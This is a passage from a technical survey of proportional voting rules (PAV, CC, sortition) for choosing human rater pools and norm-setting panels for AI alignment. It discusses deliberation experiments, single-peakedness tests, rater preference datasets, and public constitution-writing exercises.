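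The guarantee has two parameters, α and γ. It applies to any group of at least t × α quotas, where α is greater than 1. The sum of the distances from each voter in the group to their t nearest panel members is at most γ times the group's total distance to the t candidates who suit it best, where γ = 1 + 6.71 × α/(α − 1). When α = 2, γ is about 14.

This is a weak guarantee for majority votes. If α is 2, a bloc with 60 per cent of the voters is guaranteed only 30 per cent of the seats. Guaranteeing it half of the seats requires α to be at most 1.2, which makes γ at least 41. Kalayci and Kempe (2026), in *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation*, prove a more useful guarantee for the same rule. If ℓ quotas of voters are clustered around ℓ candidates, at least ℓ panel members are near some member of the group, up to a constant factor in the distance.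 A compact majority of voters therefore gets a majority of panel members reasonably close to it.

In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) assume that a panel chooses the option with the lowest total distance to its members. They divide this option's total distance to the whole population by the lowest total for any option. If a fixed rule picks a small panel without knowing the options, this ratio can be close to 5. In the proof's example, everybody is equally far from everybody else, the members slightly prefer one option, and everyone outside the panel strongly prefers the other. Three or more people on a line can't all be equally far apart, and a good panel can do much better there.

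A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of a seat keeps the expected ratio below 3. This ratio approaches 1 as the panel grows, and the number of members needed to bring it close to 1 depends on the number of options but not on the size of the population. An individual draw can still be very bad. In our example with three blocs, a random panel of 21 would leave the 60 per cent bloc without a majority about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a panel of 101.

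*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the whole panel is from the public by the average distance that opinions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. We calculate that in the same example, a random panel of 21 is off by about 6 per cent of the line's length on average, and this error shrinks as the panel grows. A large CC panel is off by about 7 per cent, however many seats it has. So when the public is lopsided and the panel decides by unweighted majority vote, a large enough random panel can be safer than a CC panel.

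### What discussion does to a panel

Chamberlin and Courant wanted both a panel's deliberations and its decisions to be representative. Members too few to win a vote may still change how others vote.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that a group tends to move further in the direction it already leans, because its members hear more arguments for the side most of them favour and want the others to think well of them. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* with 63 citizens of Colorado. Small groups from liberal Boulder and from conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the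 groups became more alike, even when people stated them anonymously.

*America in One Room*, an experiment in September 2019, had the opposite result. It brought together 523 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with a control group of 844 people and found large shifts towards the other party's views. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

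The two experiments differed in several ways. The Colorado groups were like-minded and tried to agree on a joint position. The groups in *America in One Room* were mixed, had trained moderators and balanced briefing materials, could question experts, and did not have to reach a verdict. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) reports a Finnish experiment that helps to separate these conditions. It gave like-minded groups moderators, discussion rules and background information on immigration. The groups did not become more extreme, and people initially opposed to immigration became more accepting of it. Good procedures may therefore prevent polarisation even in like-minded groups, though the experiment covered only one issue in one country.

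The make-up of each discussion group may matter as much as the make-up of the panel. A PAV panel with two clusters of members could resemble *America in One Room* if the developer assigns members to groups at random, or the Colorado experiment if members sort themselves by camp. CC's extra seats for small groups are also easier to defend in a discussion than in a vote, and weighted votes could stop those seats from changing who wins. None of these experiments compared panels chosen by different voting rules, so any benefit to the discussion is still a conjecture.

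Discussion before the election might make the choice of rule less important. *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023) simulated voters who deliberate before they choose a panel. After effective deliberation, simple approval voting performed as well as more complex rules. But real people may not change their minds in the same way as the simulated voters.

An AI system can also mediate the discussion. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner from the predicted rankings. The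 participants then criticised the statement and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and group members' views were closer together afterwards. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms while still reflecting the majority's position. Because the participants communicated only through the system, a panel whose members argue face to face may behave differently.

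## Whether opinions about AI behaviour lie on a line

The left-to-right method for CC, the guarantee that software can find the best PAV panel quickly, and the median argument for a panel's decisions all assume that opinions lie on a line. A developer can test this assumption on the ballots before relying on it.

### Three ways to test for a line

The strictest test is whether one order of the candidates fits every voter. For rankings, Elkind and colleagues describe a fast algorithm that builds the line from the ends inward. Only the two candidates at the ends of a line can come last on any ballot, so the algorithm places the last-ranked candidates there, removes them from the ballots and repeats, checking which side each new candidate belongs on.

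A single voter can make this test fail. Suppose the candidates are three norms for borderline requests, where a is "answer unless it would be illegal", b is "judge each case on its merits" and c is "refuse if in doubt". One voter ranks them abc and another cba, and both rankings fit a line with the norms in the order a, b, c. A third voter cares most about predictability, dislikes case-by-case judgment and ranks them acb. Each norm then comes last on one ballot, so no line fits all three voters. If another 1,000 people voted like the first two, the original line would fit 1,002 of the 1,003 voters, but the profile would still fail the test.

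A more forgiving test finds the smallest number of voters or candidates to remove so that the rest fit a line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) use the share of voters who fit the best line, which they call *proximity to single-peakedness*. A high share means little when there are few options. Any ranking of three options fits two of the three possible lines, so the best line always fits at least two-thirds of the voters. This minimum falls to a third with four options and to 13 per cent with five.

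Survey researchers often use factor analysis or a similar method instead. They place each person on one axis and calculate how much of the variation in people's answers it accounts for. That share can be low even when opinions lie on a line. The running example fits a line perfectly, but if we write each approval as 1 and everything else as 0, the best single axis accounts for only 54 per cent of the variation. This axis separates the voters who approve b from those who approve d. A second axis accounts for another 36 per cent and separates the two ends from the middle, because voters at opposite ends both reject c.

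### Ballots from real elections

Real rankings almost never pass the strict test. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, checked 379 profiles with tied rankings from the PrefLib library and found that no way of breaking the ties made any of them single-peaked. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) reports the same result for 25 other PrefLib files, 20 of them from figure skating.

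Most real profiles aren't close to fitting on a line either. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built 6,000 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters each from sources such as sports results and music charts. Only 1.3 per cent were single-peaked, and nearly all of these came from weekly boxing rankings that barely changed. Making the typical election single-peaked required removing about 23 of its 30 voters. But many of these "voters" are race laps or daily charts, so there is little reason to expect their rankings to fit a shared political or moral line.

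Ballots from two constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election are a better guide to human opinion. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) searched for the lines that fitted the most voters, using only ballots that ranked every candidate. The table adds our calculation of how often a random ranking would fit a given line.

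| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete rankings | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Voters who fit the best single line | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Random rankings that fit a given line | 0.07% | 0.0004% |
| Voters who fit the best pair of lines found | 65.7% | 47.3% |

The best line fits far more voters than chance would predict, so the rankings have some one-dimensional structure. But it leaves out at least 97 per cent of voters.

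Two lines fit much better than one, partly because the two-dimensional test is more lenient. A voter has to prefer x to y only if x lies between y and the voter's favourite on both lines. When Sui and colleagues also let each voter misplace up to two candidates in Dublin West and three in Dublin North, the best pair of lines fitted more than 99 per cent of voters in both. They acknowledge that a weaker assumption also predicts less. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with four candidates or fewer passes the two-dimensional test, so a good fit on a list of four norms would be no evidence that opinions lie on two lines.

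### Discussion can bring opinions closer to a line

People who have talked an issue through may come to see it in similar terms even if they still disagree about what to do. List and colleagues tested this with data from nine deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of the public answers questions, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and with experts, and answers again. The polls covered 13 issues, which the researchers sorted by how much public attention each had already received.

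| Prior public attention | Issues | Share fitting the best line before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The largest increase, from 52 to 80 per cent, was in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The four options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they had an obvious order. An experiment within this poll suggests that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the other half second, and in each half most or all of the increase came during that discussion.

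The figures for high-attention issues are less impressive than they look, because each had only three options. On the future of the British monarchy, 65 per cent fitted the best line both before and after, about the two-thirds that any set of strict rankings would reach. (Ties can bring the share slightly lower.)

Learning seems to contribute to the increase. Where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by an average of 15 percentage points among participants who ended the weekend well informed and 5 points among the rest. First choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, so growing consensus doesn't explain the change.

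The question of how readily a model should refuse requests resembles the New Haven question, because its options also have a natural order. Discussion before the vote might therefore bring the ballots closer to a line. But the voters would have to take part, not just those who win seats. Even after a weekend of discussion, more than a third of participants on the typical low-attention issue didn't fit a line.

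### What rater data show about AI preferences

An ordinary reward model can't show whether opinions about AI lie on a line. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard training treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared judgment. The resulting model gives each answer a single score, so it ranks the answers the same way for everyone, whereas people at different points on a line have different favourites.

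Finding a line therefore requires data that record who made each choice, as two public datasets do. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, who mostly chose their own topics and so rarely judged the same answers. In the newer Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries, different people respond to the same prompts, making disagreement easier to study (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026). Its creators also surveyed people using two dimensions that sociologists use to compare national cultures (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They chose these dimensions in advance and warn that preferences differ in other ways too.

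In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of disagreement in both datasets. They used an existing reward model to turn each answer into 4,096 numbers, and predicted each person's choices by giving each number a weight. They split each person's weights into a part that all users share and a personal part built from at most 20 common patterns. If people differed along a line, one pattern would be enough.

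The personal parts didn't improve predictions. On Community Alignment, the shared weights correctly predicted 67 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, 3 percentage points more than the original reward model. Adding the personal parts changed this by less than 0.1 points. In both datasets, another user's weights predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own weights did.

To check that the method could find disagreement, Eldagla and colleagues ran it on 60 simulated people with conflicting tastes, where a person's own weights scored 40 points higher than someone else's. When they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method would therefore probably have detected a strong pattern of the kind they planted, but it could have missed a weaker or more complicated one. The Community Alignment sample had only 200 users,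 all writing in English, and PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person.

The result doesn't mean that people agree about AI. A third of the choices remained unpredictable. Similarly, in *PEBS* (2026), a single model trained on pooled PRISM data predicted only 64 per cent of choices by people outside its training data. Some of the unpredicted choices may be careless answers. Others may reflect real disagreements about a few sensitive requests, which are hard to detect among many ordinary ones.

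Other studies describe preferences with a few dimensions, but this doesn't show that people's opinions have that structure. LoRe, a method from 2025, treats each person's taste as a mixture of a few shared reward patterns. Eldagla and colleagues report that a data-processing bug affected its published accuracies. On corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe did about 3 points worse than the original reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests a similar approach on PRISM participants played by a language model, so any simple structure may come from the role-play. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes preferences about model responses using 15 dimensions proposed by a language model. These dimensions make the preferences easier to describe, but they don't establish that 15 is the right number.

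Finding two opinion groups in a public consultation on a model's rules also wouldn't establish that opinions lie on a line. Pol.is, for example, places participants on a two-dimensional map and groups them by how they voted, but two groups may disagree about one question or about twenty. If the organisers published the individual votes, anyone could count how many ballots fit the best line.

### When a panel has to cover two issues

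Opinions most plausibly lie on a line when they concern a single issue with options that differ by degree, such as how readily an AI should refuse requests. This is less plausible for a bundle of issues such as privacy, political balance and tone, because someone who wants few refusals may want either strict or relaxed privacy rules. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) hints that simple patterns can weaken quickly as topics are added. Respondents chose between pairs of budgets, one of which was closer to their own ideal. With three spending topics, about three-quarters of them chose the closer budget every time. With four or five topics, fewer than half did, although these groups had only about 30 people each.

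Ignoring a second issue can leave a large minority without a voice. Suppose 100 voters fill four seats, so the quota is 25. Half of them want few refusals and half want many. Separately, 70 are happy for the model to remember personal details and 30 object. If the two issues are unrelated, there are four groups:

| View on refusals | View on memory | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Accept | 35 |
| Many | Accept | 35 |
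| Few | Object | 15 |
| Many | Object | 15 |

A panel with two members from each of the first two groups matches the public exactly on refusals. All four members hold the majority view on memory, although the 30 objectors make up more than a full quota.

PAV may or may not choose this panel, depending on what voters mean by an approval:

- If they approve everyone who shares their view on refusals, PAV gives each side two seats. It takes no account of memory, so the panel may or may not include an objector.
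- If they approve everyone who shares their view on memory, the objectors get one seat out of four. But all four members might then want few refusals.
- If they approve only candidates who agree with them on both issues, PAV chooses exactly the panel above. A second seat for either large group adds 35/2 = 17.5 points, while a first seat for either small group adds 15.

In the third case the panel is even in the core. The objectors can claim only one seat, and no more than 15 of them approve of any one candidate. With six seats instead of four, PAV would give them two.

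All three kinds of ballot fit a line, because each divides the voters into separate blocs. Passing the test may therefore mean only that the ballots hide the second issue. Rankings would reveal it here if voters put candidates who disagree with them on both issues last. Each of the four groups would then rank a different kind of candidate last, so no line would fit.

A better panel would have two members from the first group, one from the second and one from the fourth, which would split two to two on refusals and three to one on memory. A developer could find it by requiring a fair split on each issue separately. The developer could also choose a separate panel for each issue, which would make it more likely that each set of ballots fits a line.

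### What still holds without a line

PAV satisfies EJR even when opinions don't lie on a line, and its panels of up to seven members are still in the core. But as the two-issue example shows, these guarantees cover only the agreement that voters express on their ballots.

If opinions don't lie on a line, a developer can no longer be sure of finding the best panel quickly, though the greedy method and its guarantee still apply. The loss is greater for rankings, because a core panel may not exist.

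The median argument also fails, because majority cycles become possible even when preferences are single-peaked in two dimensions. These cycles may be uncommon in practice. In 86 per cent of the elections that Boehmer and Schaar studied, one candidate beat every other by majority vote, although hardly any of the elections were single-peaked.

A panel can also keep some of the median rule's protection against dishonest voting by deciding questions one at a time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person judges a model's answers by a weighted sum of the answers' features. Under that assumption, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences if a separate majority vote settles each choice between two answers.

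If opinions about AI behaviour don't lie on a single line, a panel has no single middle or pair of extremes. A member in the middle on refusals may hold an extreme view on privacy, so a developer who worries about having too many members at the extremes or none in the middle has to check each issue separately.

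## Choosing raters and public panels for AI systems

Panel members can shape a model by comparing its answers or by writing norms for it. When raters compare answers, developers usually train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more often raters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Further training then makes the original model more likely to give high-scoring answers. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They can apply written norms through *constitutional AI*, in which a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a given principle. These choices replace the raters' comparisons.

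The make-up of the rater pool can change which answer scores higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data, a reward model ranks answers by how often a random rater prefers them to a random alternative, which gives the same order as Borda points. In the earlier example, the public has blocs of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and CC scored by distance gives the largest bloc only 10 of 21 seats. Suppose that bloc prefers answer A and the other two prefer answer B. A scores higher in a proportional pool, but if the CC panel does the rating, B scores higher and training moves the model towards an answer that most of the public likes less.

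### What the raters are for

Whether that matters depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can be an *extension* of the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority*, which means that the developer has a reason to follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees with it. Each role calls for different people:

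| Role | Example of a question | Whom to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Experts |
| Evidence about community standards | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | A representative sample |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative group |

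OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project used raters as an extension of its designers. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they set a soft cut-off for applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. That test makes sense for an extension, but it would undermine a panel with authority, whose members must be free to disagree. Coyne also warns against judging such a panel by how well its members agree with one another. A company that advertises independent raters but filters out dissenters appears to share responsibility for the model while keeping control of it.

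Proportional rules don't help with the first two rows of the table. For the other two, PAV or Monroe's rule is the natural choice if the panel is small. CC is still better for finding out how a model might harm people, partly because, as Coyne argues, those at risk are often the only ones who can foresee the harm.

Coyne bases raters' authority on random and representative selection, partly because nobody elected them. A panel elected by PAV might have a stronger claim to authority, but only if the voters represented the public. The developer would also have to agree in advance to follow the panel's decisions. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question, so one developer might need several panels.

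The idea of explicitly choosing a jury of raters goes back at least to *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. As Coyne describes it, the system models every rater in the dataset individually, and the developer then decides which people or groups should determine the verdict, and in what proportion. This makes the choice of jury visible but still leaves it to the developer, although a voting rule could select the jury instead.

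### Drawing raters by lot

The best-developed alternative to a voting rule is *sortition*, the method that citizens' assemblies use. The organisers set demographic quotas and choose at random among the panels that meet them. Sana and colleagues use a version called LEXIMIN. It picks the lottery over acceptable panels that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. If 90 volunteers have a degree and ten don't, and a panel of ten needs five of each, each graduate has a 1 in 18 chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 1 in 2 chance.

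A developer can use such a lottery in training in two ways. With a *hard panel*, the developer draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. With a *soft panel*, the developer keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each rater by their chance of selection, so a non-graduate in the example would count nine times as much as a graduate. Sana and colleagues prove that the hard panel's training objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is the same as the soft panel's.

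They tested both in February 2026 on PRISM, the dataset from the previous section that records who made each choice. The quotas came from US population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a category with 20 per cent of the population needed 18 to 22 per cent of the seats. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members.

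The researchers then used DPO to train three small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As a yardstick they took a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write for Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and for each of the 3,000 questions it ranked the competing models' answers five times, in random order. An answer got 4 points for first place and 0 for last. The table shows the results for the largest model:

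| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The hard panel's model beat the model trained on all raters in 62 per cent of direct comparisons, and the soft panel's model beat it in 52 per cent. The order was the same for all three model sizes, and the gaps grew with size. For example, the soft panel's lead over unweighted training rose from 0.04 points to 0.08.

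Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produce a model closer to the public's values. The soft panel's small gain fits that conclusion, but its weighting also stopped raters with many comparisons from counting more than others, which may explain part of the gain. The hard panel's lead was much larger, putting it 0.45 points ahead of the soft panel. Demographic balance alone shouldn't produce that gap, because the two methods have the same objective on average.

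Dataset size is another possible explanation, because the trained models' scores fall as the number of comparisons rises. Every model trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the hard panel's comparisons. The researchers retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as the others' had, and the order of the models stayed the same. But the hard panel's model still saw its data about 12 times. The study has no random group of 145 raters for comparison. The researchers also drew only one hard panel, and their confidence intervals come from resampling the rankings, so the intervals don't show how much a different draw would have changed the result.

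The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used one family of models and an automated judge, and their quotas covered one attribute at a time, not combinations such as older women without a degree. Few datasets record raters' demographics, and collecting this information raises privacy concerns. The researchers also had to accept raters from outside the United States to fill the quotas. Only 56 of the 145 members of the "American" panel were in PRISM's US group, and 27 were in the UK group.

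### When the demographics match but the views don't

That panel closely matched the US population on seven attributes, but most of its members weren't taking part as Americans. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values". Their accuracy as proxies depends on how well demographics predict opinion.

Suppose a public of 100 people has 25 younger women, 25 younger men, 25 older women and 25 older men. In each group, five people object to a model remembering personal details. A lottery fills a panel of eight, with two seats reserved for each group. The 20 objectors' proportional share is more than one and a half seats, but there is a 16 per cent chance that they get none. Without demographic quotas, the chance would also be 16 per cent. The quotas guarantee the right number of older women, but they don't improve the objectors' chance of a seat, because the objection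 is equally common in every group.

PAV and CC choose panels using voters' approvals. If each voter approves the candidates who share their view on memory, PAV gives the objectors one seat and everyone else seven, and CC gives the objectors at least one. Neither rule uses demographics, so all eight members could be older men. A developer could combine the two approaches by choosing the panel with the highest PAV score among those that meet the quotas, but this can break the guarantees. Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman. If half the voters approve only one man and the other half approve only a different man, the panel can't represent both halves.

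A lottery has two advantages that no ballot-based rule can match. People cannot improve their chances of selection by misstating their opinions, because the lottery ignores opinions. And if the pool resembles the public, the panel will on average be proportional on every issue, including issues nobody asked about.

The risk of missing a view also shrinks quickly as a panel drawn by lot grows. A panel of 145 people drawn at random from the public has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a view that 5 per cent of people hold. So the case for PAV is strongest for panels of perhaps 10 or 20 members who have to meet and deliberate. For a large rater pool, the bigger danger is that people with some views never volunteer, and a lottery among volunteers can't correct that unless its quotas happen to track those views.

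### What companies have asked the public

The standard of comparison in Sana and colleagues' study came from an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them by race because its tools didn't track race.

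The organisers also accepted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, explains that without this screening, people in the pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues judged that the screening wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But the sample could match the population on all four attributes and still lack the people least engaged with AI, who may well want different things from it.

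Participants voted on Pol.is and could add statements after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation. Pol.is sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the organisers ranked statements by its bridging score, the product of the two groups' approval rates. They took the highest-scoring statements until these contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution had at the time. They then merged similar statements to produce a constitution of 75 principles, which Anthropic (2023) published beside its own.

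This was a multiwinner election with statements as candidates, but the rule wasn't proportional. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723, so at least 72 per cent of each group agreed with each one. This protects the two groups from each other, but not a minority within either group. In the worst case, more than a quarter of a group could disagree with all 75 principles. With about 1,000 voters and 75 places, fourteen people make up a quota. If any fourteen of those dissenters agreed on another statement, the selection would violate justified representation. Bachmann and colleagues also point out that the process offers no formal guarantees.

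A consensus rule may still be the better choice for a constitution. One rejected statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. A proportional rule might have selected both, which would have given the grader model contradictory instructions. On a panel of people, the same disagreement would be a reason to seat both sides. However, the consensus rule limits what Sana and colleagues' result can show. Their measure contains only norms that are popular in both groups, so a model could score well on it and still neglect every minority view.

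Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on a test covering nine social categories. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless.

OpenAI's largest published exercise concerned its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, rather than voting on norms. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model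 about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned these gaps into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about preferences but had no authority. The company also focused on preferences the participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

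In January 2026 OpenAI published more data from the same people. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four that have high average ratings and don't conflict with one another.

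Choosing four criteria by average rating is closer to approval voting than to PAV, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. About 17 people contributed to each prompt, so with four places, five like-minded people would make up a quota. But a proportional rule couldn't have used all the data, because each criterion that a participant added was rated only by that participant.

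The researchers checked both versions with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. Each version ordered pairs of answers as the crowd did about three-quarters of the time, so dropping the conflicting criteria made almost no difference by this measure. But the measure compares each version with the crowd's average ranking, which means that losing a minority's criteria would hardly affect the result.

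Anthropic took a different course in 2026 with a new constitution for Claude, written by company staff. It moved away from a simple list of principles, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and found that 64 per cent feared job losses. Such a survey can inform a company's decisions, but it doesn't select norms or give anyone a seat on a panel. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still lists collective alignment among its investments.

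### What a panel chosen by PAV or CC would need

There appears to be no published case of a developer using PAV or CC to choose a rater pool or a norm-setting panel. The consultations above recruited people by demographics or availability, and chose statements by consensus or average rating. Bachmann and colleagues observe that developers rarely use methods from voting theory to combine raters' feedback.

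Such a panel would first need ballots about viewpoints. Nobody can form an opinion of 1,000 strangers, so the practical approach is to ask everyone the same questions and have a computer work out who agrees with whom. A voter might then approve every candidate who agrees with the voter on at least 24 of 30 questions. The 2023 experiment shows that about 1,000 people will each cast this many votes, but its participants voted on different statements. Two people who each vote on 35 of 275 statements at random have only four or five in common, too few to tell whether one could represent the other.

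The designer of the questionnaire would have a lot of power. No one can earn a seat for a view that the questions don't cover, and because opinions about AI may not lie on one line, the questions would have to cover several issues. The cut-off also matters. If 15 matching answers were enough, ballots would be much wider, and with wide ballots PAV can leave the centre or the extremes without seats.

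Next, the panel needs a pool of candidates with several people for each sizeable viewpoint, since a group can't claim three seats if it agrees on only one candidate. The simplest source is a lottery, in which a developer invites people at random, has everyone who accepts fill in the questionnaire, and uses PAV to choose 20 of them. If the same people are both voters and candidates, PAV will reproduce any bias in who accepted. The developer could reduce that bias by weighting the ballots, as the soft panel does with comparisons. In the earlier example, the ballot of each volunteer without a degree would count nine times as much as a graduate's.

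Protection against misreporting is the hardest requirement to meet, and Peters proved that no proportional rule can fully provide it. With questionnaires, voters could try to gain by hiding their common opinions and stressing their rare ones. Candidates with extreme views might also give moderate answers to win a seat. The guarantees for small groups apply to fake voters too, so with 1,000 voters and 20 seats, about 50 false accounts that all approve the same candidate could secure a seat.

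Some precautions are fairly easy to take. Checking identities deals with false accounts, and drawing the candidates by lot makes it hard to organise a slate in advance. A developer could also derive the ballots from comparisons that raters made before anyone announced a selection, when they had no reason to misstate their views. Once the panel has started work, the developer can check members' ratings against the answers that won them their seats. None of this removes the incentive that Peters identified, but a voter who doesn't know how others will answer can't easily tell which opinions are safe to hide.

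A developer could use Sana and colleagues' method to test whether the extra work is worthwhile. The developer would draw several panels of the same size with each selection method (PAV, CC, quota lottery and plain lottery) and train a model on each panel. Using several panels per method would separate the effect of the method from chance differences between panels. The evaluation would have to include norms that divide the public, because a list of consensus norms can't reveal whether a minority's seat on the panel changed the model.

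## Replacing a population by a few rankings or reward models

Even a well-chosen panel of people can't check every answer a model gives, but reward models can. A developer might therefore train a few reward models to stand in for the public and vote on the model's answers. The developer must then choose which k reward models should replace n people.

A reward model scores answers, so it can rank any list of them. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore study how to turn n rankings of the same candidates into k rankings that represent them. Here the candidates are possible answers, and the panel's members are rankings. The k rankings may repeat and need not match any real voter's ranking.

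### Three kinds of proportionality

The paper defines three requirements, all based on the quota of n/k voters. Each applies to every whole number t from 1 to k:

- **Positional proportionality:** if at least t quotas of voters have a candidate in their top ℓ, so must at least t of the outputs.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** if at least t quotas of voters prefer x to y, at least t outputs must rank x above y.
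- **Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC):** if at least t quotas of voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, in whatever order within the set, so must at least t outputs.

The paper's example has two outputs and four voters, whose rankings are abc, abc, bca and cab, so a quota is two voters. The first three rows of the table show that no requirement implies another, and the last row shows that all of them can be met together in this example.

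| Outputs | Positional | Pairwise | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| acb, cba | Yes | No, b is never above c | No, a and b are never the top two |
| bac, cab | No, a is never first | Yes | No, a is never first |
| abc, bac | No, c is never in the top two | No, c is never above a | Yes |
| abc, cab | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Matching and network flow

A computer can always find outputs that satisfy positional proportionality, and can do so quickly. The method uses a table with a column for each output and a row for each rank. In the example, a must come first at least once, and b and c must each reach the top two at least once. The method fills the cells from the top, starting with the appearances required at the highest ranks: a, then c and b, then each candidate's remaining appearance. The rows then contain ac, ba and bc. There are always enough cells, because the top ℓ ranks of n ballots have only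 ℓn places, so the appearances required in the top ℓ rows add up to at most ℓk, the number of cells in those rows.

The first column is now abb, which isn't a ranking. Swapping the two entries in the last row gives the columns abc and cab. Swaps within a row don't change any candidate's rank, so the requirement still holds.

Suitable swaps always exist. Any s candidates together fill sk cells, and each row has only k cells, so these candidates appear in at least s different rows. By Hall's marriage theorem, every candidate can then be matched to a different row. The matched entries form one complete ranking, and the same argument applies to the rest of the table.

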